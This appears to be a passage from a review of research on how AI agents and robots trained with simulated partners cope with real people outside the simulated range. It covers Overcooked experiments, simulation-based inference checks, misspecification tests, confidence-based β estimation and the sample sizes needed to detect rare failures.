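The paper states that the existing methods for improving robustness do better than ordinary training on this measure, but in its own results one of those methods, PALM, has the worst area of the four. The difference from ordinary training is small and the search involves chance, so PALM may be no less robust, but these results don't support the claim that it is more robust. The robot in the last row was trained on failures from the same kind of search used to evaluate it, so its low area may not carry over to other kinds of failure.

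Both studies define the unfamiliar in terms of simulated people. PALM's "outside" partners came from the same program as its training partners and differed in where they itched or wanted to go. RIGID counts movements as "natural" if they resemble those of one simulated person. If that person has no tremor, the discriminator may rate a real user with a tremor as unnatural, and a designer who looks only at natural failures could dismiss someone the robot is meant to help. The RIGID paper acknowledges this problem and suggests using recordings of real people. Its discriminator also judges postures one at a time, so it can't tell whether they come in a strange order.

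### From simulated bodies to real ones

More recent studies have tested robots trained in simulation on real people they had not encountered before. *GenPHRI* (2026) trained robots on 100 simulated bodies to wipe a person's back and legs and to scratch a forearm, then tested them on 12 people without further training. The robots reached 39% to 80% of their targets on average, depending on the condition, and results varied considerably between participants. The participants were 18 to 35 years old, so the test left out most of the people who need help washing.

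*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a robot that helps people stand up. When the team first ran the simulation-trained policy on the physical robot, its arms moved towards the right place but did not reliably rise high enough. The researchers briefly retrained the policy on five real demonstrations totalling about six and a half minutes. The robot then helped one able-bodied volunteer stand. This volunteer had not appeared in the demonstrations or in the motion data used to simulate people. The initial shortfall may have been due as much to the robot as to differences between people.

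Trials that compare two agents with people usually can't show how much worse either agent performs when a person falls outside the range of partners it trained with. In Overcooked, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports 22% to 47% more reward with human partners than an earlier method, HiPT. This comparison helps in choosing between the agents, but both could still do much worse with people than with their training partners. Measuring that drop requires scores for the same agent on the same task with both training partners and people.

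### People who adapt

A person who learns from the agent falls outside any population of fixed partners, however many values of β or planning depth it contains. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter, and *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to more tests and real people.

The experiment uses a version of Overcooked in which two cooks stand on opposite sides of a counter and can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks must choose the same one without talking. Training follows the levels of reasoning described earlier. Each level-0 cook is a script that always makes the same salad. The level-1 cooks learn to adapt to these scripts by training with them. The level-2 agent then trains with ten level-1 cooks, which no longer learn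 between games but still respond to what their partner does.

Agents trained only with the scripts succeeded in about 95% of episodes with those scripts. The same agents succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes with adaptive cooks that were new to them, depending on the agent's design. Training the same six designs with adaptive cooks raised the success rate with new adaptive cooks to between 68% and 92%. The improvement was statistically significant for four of the six designs when the test treated each partner, rather than each episode, as one observation.

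The agents failed because they had learned to follow, the weakness that Sriraman and colleagues describe in agents trained with unchanging partners. The level-1 cooks, which also trained with scripts, committed after the script did in 86% of episodes, and two cooks that each wait for the other make no progress. The level-2 agent learned to commit first and did so in 80% of episodes, compared with only 23% to 46% for agents trained with scripts. Its partner usually followed.

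Going first works only if the partner can follow. In a larger kitchen with six salads, each adaptive cook could make only two of them. GPT-6.1, a language model with no practice at the game, succeeded in 89% of episodes in the first kitchen but 33% in this one. Its success rate rose from 16% to 46% over five episodes with the same partner, so it was slowly working out what the partner could do. A level-2 agent that had trained with limited cooks succeeded in 77% of episodes. It had learned to pick up an ingredient, watch how the partner reacted, and often switch to another if the partner couldn't use it.

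PACE, an earlier method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner, always succeeded with two of the eight adaptive cooks in the shorter paper, but only 40% of the time with each of the other six. The level-2 agent's lowest success rate with any of the eight was 60%.

Sampling every way of adapting can't solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with all possible adaptive partners in a repeated game, even when each partner is guaranteed to cooperate with at least one fixed strategy. Biswas and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that people reason about what their partner will do, but acknowledge that real people may adapt in other ways. They also point out that their unfamiliar simulated cooks come from the same process as the training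 cooks, whereas people do not.

Twenty-five people recruited online each played two rounds of five episodes with the level-2 agent and two with PACE, which had trained with scripted partners. The teams completed 80% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52% with PACE (p = 0.024). Results improved during a round with the level-2 agent and stayed flat with PACE. This is the most direct evidence so far that practice with adaptive partners helps an agent work with real strangers, although the two agents differed in more than their training partners. The improvement within a round could have come from the people learning to follow the agent, the agent adjusting to them, or both.

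## How can one tell that a real person is outside the range?

Before training an agent, a designer can check for this using only the simulator and some recordings of people. The designer simulates a few thousand partners and measures features of their play, such as how often they change jobs, how long they hesitate and how many soups they deliver. The same features of each recorded person should fall within the simulated spread. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to fitting simulators, calls this a prior predictive check. If simulated cooks change jobs after 10% to 50% of their decisions and a recorded cook does so after 80%, the sampled range probably doesn't contain that cook.

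A person can also be ordinary on each feature but unusual in how the features combine, like the far-sighted planner with clumsy hands. To catch such cases, the guide recommends estimating how probable each combination of features is in the simulated data. A person whose combination is far less probable than that of any simulated partner is likely to be outside the range.

### Checking each recorded person

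A posterior predictive check tests whether the model can reproduce a particular person once it has been fitted to them.

1. **Fit the person.** From one person's recorded choices, the program calculates which parameter settings are plausible.
2. **Simulate that person many times.** It draws several hundred of those settings and lets each one choose in the situations the person faced.
3. **Compare the features.** If nearly all the simulated copies change jobs less often than the person did, the model fails on that feature even at its best settings.

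The check's usefulness depends on which features it compares. Suppose a cook picks the worse of two options, one unit apart, in 5 of 20 choices. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.1, and simulated cooks with that β also make 5 mistakes on average. Because the fit already matches the number of mistakes, comparing that number reveals nothing. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends "severe tests", which are likely to fail if the model would mislead the user about what matters most. For β, one such test compares how often the cook makes small and large mistakes. A cook who errs 27% of the time when the options are one unit apart has a β of about 1, and should err only 5% of the time when they are three units apart. If the cook errs 27% of the time in both cases, something other than β is causing the mistakes.

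Psychologists often run these checks on groups. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) simulates each participant 500 times using the model fitted to that participant, but pools everyone's simulated trials before comparing them with the data. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) counts a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated group means fall within 0.05 of the real mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both comparisons are reasonable for describing a group, but they can hide individuals the model fails to reproduce. Energy distance would detect missing variation, but it wouldn't identify those people either.

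Checking people one by one produces many false positives. With 100 people, ten features and 95% intervals, about 50 of the 1,000 measurements will fall outside their intervals by chance, even if the model is perfect. The designer can find a baseline by running the same procedure on 100 simulated partners, who are all inside the range by construction, and counting how many measurements fall outside their intervals.

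### Tests for misspecified simulators

Some cognitive models have no formula for the probability of a person's choices, only a program that simulates those choices. Researchers can fit such models with simulation-based inference, in which they train a neural network on simulated play to infer parameters from behaviour. The trained network can estimate a new person's parameters almost instantly, but it has learned only from simulated people. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this method, warns that when data are unlike the simulations, the network's answer may no longer correspond to any proper Bayesian calculation.

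Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, show that these wrong answers can look legitimate. A posterior predictive check starts from the same answers, so it is only an indirect test. They instead test the data before any parameters are estimated. One part of their network condenses each person's data into a short list of numbers, and training pushes the lists of simulated people into a standard bell curve. The test then measures how far the lists of real people are from those of simulated ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

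$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,\kappa(x,x')+\mathbb E\,\kappa(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,\kappa(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are two real people, y and y′ are two simulated ones, and κ measures how similar two people's lists are. The result is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. To set the threshold, the program repeatedly draws simulated groups the same size as the real one and finds the value that only 5% of them exceed.

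One experiment used the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The researchers replaced 10% of the simulated responses with fast guesses, slow responses that mimic mind-wandering, or both. The error in the table is the distance between the network's estimates and those of a slower, trusted method.

| Contamination | Test score | Error in the estimates |
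|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Fast guesses | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Both | 2.33 | 1.90 |

The test score rose with the error, so a designer could use it to tell when the estimates were unreliable. But these scores came from comparing 100 contaminated data sets with 1,000 clean ones, and a single person is much harder to judge. In an experiment with epidemic models, the test used with one data set detected a missing component between 63% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the component. With five data sets, it detected all three missing components almost every time.

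The test's ability to detect a mismatch depends on which features of the data the network keeps. In a simple example with two unknown averages, the test missed changes in the noise when the network kept two numbers, but detected them when it kept four. Those changes distorted the estimates of the four-number network but hardly affected those of the two-number network. A designer who doesn't know which features to keep can instead train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes high classifier accuracy as a sign that the simulator is missing something.

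An alarm can mean that the cognitive model can't represent the real mechanism or that the sampling distribution gives too little weight to the right parameters. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes these two problems. Schmitt's test responds to both because it compares real people with the simulated population as a whole. To tell them apart, the designer can refit the flagged people with equal weight on every setting. The population needs new weights if they now pass the individual check, and a wider range or a new trait if they still fail.

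### Blocking deployment when the critics disagree

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* presents UARL, a method that combines randomization with a check for out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike those used in training. UARL trains several critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, to be accurate under familiar conditions and to disagree under slightly more varied ones. If the critics also disagree about data from the real system, UARL blocks the agent's deployment, widens the range of one parameter and resumes training.

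The researchers tested this on a four-legged robot, using recordings of ten runs of the real machine under an existing safe controller. The critics disagreed too much when training had varied the mass of the robot's body by up to 1 kg in either direction, but they passed the check when it had varied by up to 3 kg. The robot then completed every 60-second trial, walking on concrete, carpet and terrazzo with a 3 kg load. The simulator's default range was 5 kg in either direction, so the check also kept the researchers from widening the range more than necessary.

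For human partners, a cautious existing agent could replace the safe controller and collect games with real people. But the critics would need memory to detect the cook who always uses the left-hand pot, because each situation that cook creates is ordinary and only the sequence is strange. UARL also varies one parameter at a time and depends on a representative sample of real data. If the critics never agree, the paper advises stopping to reconsider the randomization or the data, since widening the same parameter's range won't supply a missing trait.

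### Warning signs during a game

Once an agent is working with someone, it can judge whether that person is outside the range only from their choices so far. One sign is that these choices, even under the best-fitting parameters in the range, are much less probable than those of a typical simulated partner.

Another sign is an estimate at the edge of the range. Suppose the program considers every β from 1 to 20 equally likely, one option is worth one unit more than another, and a person picks the better option 11 times out of 20. The best-fitting value is 0.2, which is below the range. The program therefore assigns 92% of the probability to values between 1 and 1.5, which make up less than 3% of the range. One such person may have chosen badly by chance, but if a fifth of all users end up there, the range should extend further down. Many estimates near the top of the range are less worrying,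 because partners with β = 15 and β = 20 behave almost identically.

The estimate can also fall sharply during play. A cook who chooses correctly 19 times out of 20 has a fitted β of 2.9. If the same cook then gets 11 out of 20 right in a new kitchen, the fitted value drops to 0.2. Someone whose β was really 2.9 would do that badly only about once in five million attempts. The cook may have become tired, or the new kitchen may involve a preference or false belief that the model doesn't include.

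### The random-partner trap

Adding random partners to the pool can suppress these warnings. Suppose the pool contains four equally common types, and a person chooses between two options that differ by one unit and picks the worse one 20 times out of 20.

| Type | Chance of 20 wrong choices | Probability of the type afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (random) | 1 in 1 million | 99.6% |
| β = 0.5 | 1 in 290 million | 0.4% |
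| β = 1 | 1 in 255 billion | practically 0 |
| β = 3 | 1 in 10²⁶ | practically 0 |

The Bayesian update between types makes the agent almost certain that its partner is random, so it expects the next choice to be right half the time, even though the person has been perfectly predictable. The person may have misunderstood the goal, or may want something the model doesn't include. An agent that recognized the pattern could plan around it or explain the goal, but one that expects random behaviour will probably try to do everything itself.

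The update can't show that a person is outside the range because it only compares the types with each other. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that a model can receive all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it doesn't rule out what the agent has seen.

A low-likelihood alarm doesn't help either, because broad sampling includes random partners (β = 0), which hide the misfit. Under β = 0, every possible sequence of 20 choices has the same probability, about one in a million, so the alarm can't distinguish this person's choices from typical ones. Without random partners in the pool, the best-fitting type would be β = 0.5. The person's choices would then be about 500 times less probable than a typical sequence from that type, and the alarm could detect the misfit.

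The solution is to test the best-fitting type on its own, using features of the whole sequence. A random partner makes 10 wrong choices out of 20 on average, so the number of wrong choices shows that this person is outside the range. That number wouldn't identify the cook who always uses the left-hand pot, because he is wrong as often as a random partner. The number of pot changes would identify him, because a random cook changes pots between nine and ten times on average. The agent therefore has to check several features, including some that measure consistency.

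*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a statistical test of whether a partner behaves as hypothesized, which runs during the interaction. After each action, the program records what the hypothesized partner might have done in the same situation. It scores the real and simulated action sequences on several measures, then calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the hypothesis were true. The distribution of differences can be lopsided early in an interaction, so the program learns its shape as it goes instead of assuming a bell curve.

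The test is passive, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe as a possible drawback. It can't detect a mismatch in situations that never come up, and an agent acting on a false hypothesis may keep those situations from arising. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes an extreme case in which the agent keeps taking actions it believes are right, although the task requires others, and the two players repeat the same cycle forever. In a kitchen, an agent might wait indefinitely for its partner to fetch a dish because every partner type in its pool eventually does.

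### Low rationality as a sign that the model is wrong

β describes the person in a pool of simulated partners, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses it to describe the robot's model of the person. The paper calls β "model confidence" because a person who acts sensibly for reasons missing from the robot's model appears irrational under that model.

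Their robot is a small drone that has to cross a room where someone is walking. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with every step the person takes. Older steps gradually lose weight, so confidence can recover. When β is high, the drone predicts that the person will walk straight to a known goal. When β falls, the prediction spreads out over the room, and the drone has to stay further away to keep the estimated chance of a collision below 1%.

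The team recorded 16 people walking in three situations and replayed each recording with a simulated drone. For comparison, two other drones kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well.
- When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that updated β generally stayed further away than the other two and also arrived sooner.
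- When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, the three kept similar distances, but the drone that updated β was several seconds faster.

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so the comparison provides little evidence about cooperation. An agent working with someone in a kitchen also has to distinguish an erratic person from an incomplete model, whereas a drone avoiding collisions doesn't, since keeping its distance is sensible in both cases.

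*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to learning what a person wants. A robot arm carries a cup, and its model lists a few features the person might care about, such as keeping the cup near the table or away from a laptop. The robot estimates β together with the importance of each feature. If β is low for every combination of features, nothing in the model explains the person's behaviour. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

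When 12 people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model didn't include, confidence was low for every explanation. But when the movement started from a different position, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently and wrongly inferred that they cared about the laptop. An out-of-range person can go unnoticed if an available explanation happens to fit. More varied demonstrations made this error less likely.

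The method can also raise a false alarm. The robot's formula for staying near the table favoured lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the model contained the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify that feature clearly.

If the person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot needs a faster estimate:

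$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the importance of effort. Someone who pushes the cup straight down to bring it closer to the table uses little more force than necessary, so β is high. Turning the cup upright may also bring it slightly closer to the table, but very inefficiently, so β is low. The robot then changes its objective only in proportion to the probability that the known features explain the push.

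In a user study, another 12 people corrected the arm. When the robot's model lacked the feature they cared about, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the model contained the feature, the two did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted didn't differ significantly. A robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't do what the person wanted.

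### Responding to an alarm

The best response to a flag depends on how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a test flags 80% of people outside the range and 5% of everyone else. If 5% of users are outside the range, 46% of the flags are correct. If only 1% of users are outside it, the share of correct flags falls to 14%.

Of the earlier kitchen policies, policy A scores 100 with ordinary partners and 0 with those who freeze, while policy B scores 70 with both. The people who freeze are the ones outside the range here. Suppose the agent can also ask its partner whether they freeze. Asking takes 5 points off the score and always gets a correct answer.

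| Chance that the partner is outside the range | Continue with A | Switch to B | Ask, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 70 | 95 |
| 14% | 86 | 70 | 91 |
| 46% | 54 | 70 | 81 |
| 90% | 10 | 70 | 68 |

Asking the person is best when the chance that they are outside the range is between about 7% and 83%, but real people may find questions tiresome or be unable to describe their own habits. False alarms also add up over repeated tests. An agent that runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm with an ordinary partner. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore suggest changing plan only when the test keeps rejecting the agent's hypothesis about its partner.

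One suggested fallback is a maximin policy, which has the best worst-case return. This works poorly in a cooperative game if the possible partners include someone who blocks the serving area, because every policy then has the same worst case. A designer would instead have to specify a cautious policy directly, such as completing whole soups alone and staying out of the partner's way. Even that would fail in the divided kitchen, where the cooks depend on each other.

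A robot can also hand back control. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that helps people steer it towards whatever goal they seem to have. If no known goal explains their commands, the robot stops helping, watches them do the task, learns the new goal and adds it to its list. In tests, this method outperformed earlier ones when the goal was new and performed well when the goal was familiar. It suits a robot that a person can operate alone, but a cook who needs help from an agent gains little when the agent stops helping.

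Adapting to the person keeps the agent useful but takes data, and PALM's adjustment after 25 episodes brought only small gains. A broader model can respond sooner. Laidlaw and Dragan designed their distribution over whole policies to learn a person's consistent habits within a single game of less than three minutes, without anyone naming them beforehand. The model still assumes the person plays fairly well, so it may not fit a complete beginner.

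Another extension allows for occasional lapses. If every partner also presses a random key 2% of the time, the earlier odds of 1,500 to 1 from a single large mistake fall to about 19 to 1, so one slip is no longer decisive. According to *BayesFlow 2*, training with simulated outliers makes estimates much more resistant to bad data but somewhat less accurate. Allowing for lapses can also recreate the random-partner trap, because the more behaviour lapses can explain, the less often anything looks surprising. The designer still has to check whether the supposed lapses follow a pattern.

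### Finding rare failures after deployment

An average score can hide the people an agent works badly with. If an agent scores 100 with 28 people and 10 with two others, its mean is 94, which is higher than the mean of an agent that scores 90 with everyone. Reporting each person's score reveals the difference. Comparing that score with what the same person achieves with another partner also helps, because a low score may only mean that the person finds the game hard.

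Each person's score needs to be averaged over several games. Suppose the agent serves everyone equally well, but scores vary from game to game in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. With one game each, the lowest of 30 people will score about 12 points below the mean on average. With 20 games each, that gap shrinks to less than 3 points, so a person who averages 12 points below the mean probably has a real problem with the agent.

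More games don't replace more people. If the agent fails with a share p of users, the chance that n randomly chosen users include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound after a trial with no failures:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent has no failures with 30 people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of users it fails with is 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 people without a failure, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. If the true rate is 2%, a trial with 30 people will find no failures 55% of the time. Thirty people who each play 20 games produce 600 results, but the sample size for this calculation is still 30.

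The calculation also assumes that the participants are a random sample of future users. Trials that recruit students or gamers may leave out the people most likely to be outside the range, and discarding participants' data can remove more of them. Several online studies, including the one that tested TALENTS, discard the data of inactive players. Some of these players have walked away from the computer, but others may have stopped because the agent kept getting in their way or left them nothing to do. Counting inactive players separately and asking why they stopped would keep those failures in the results.
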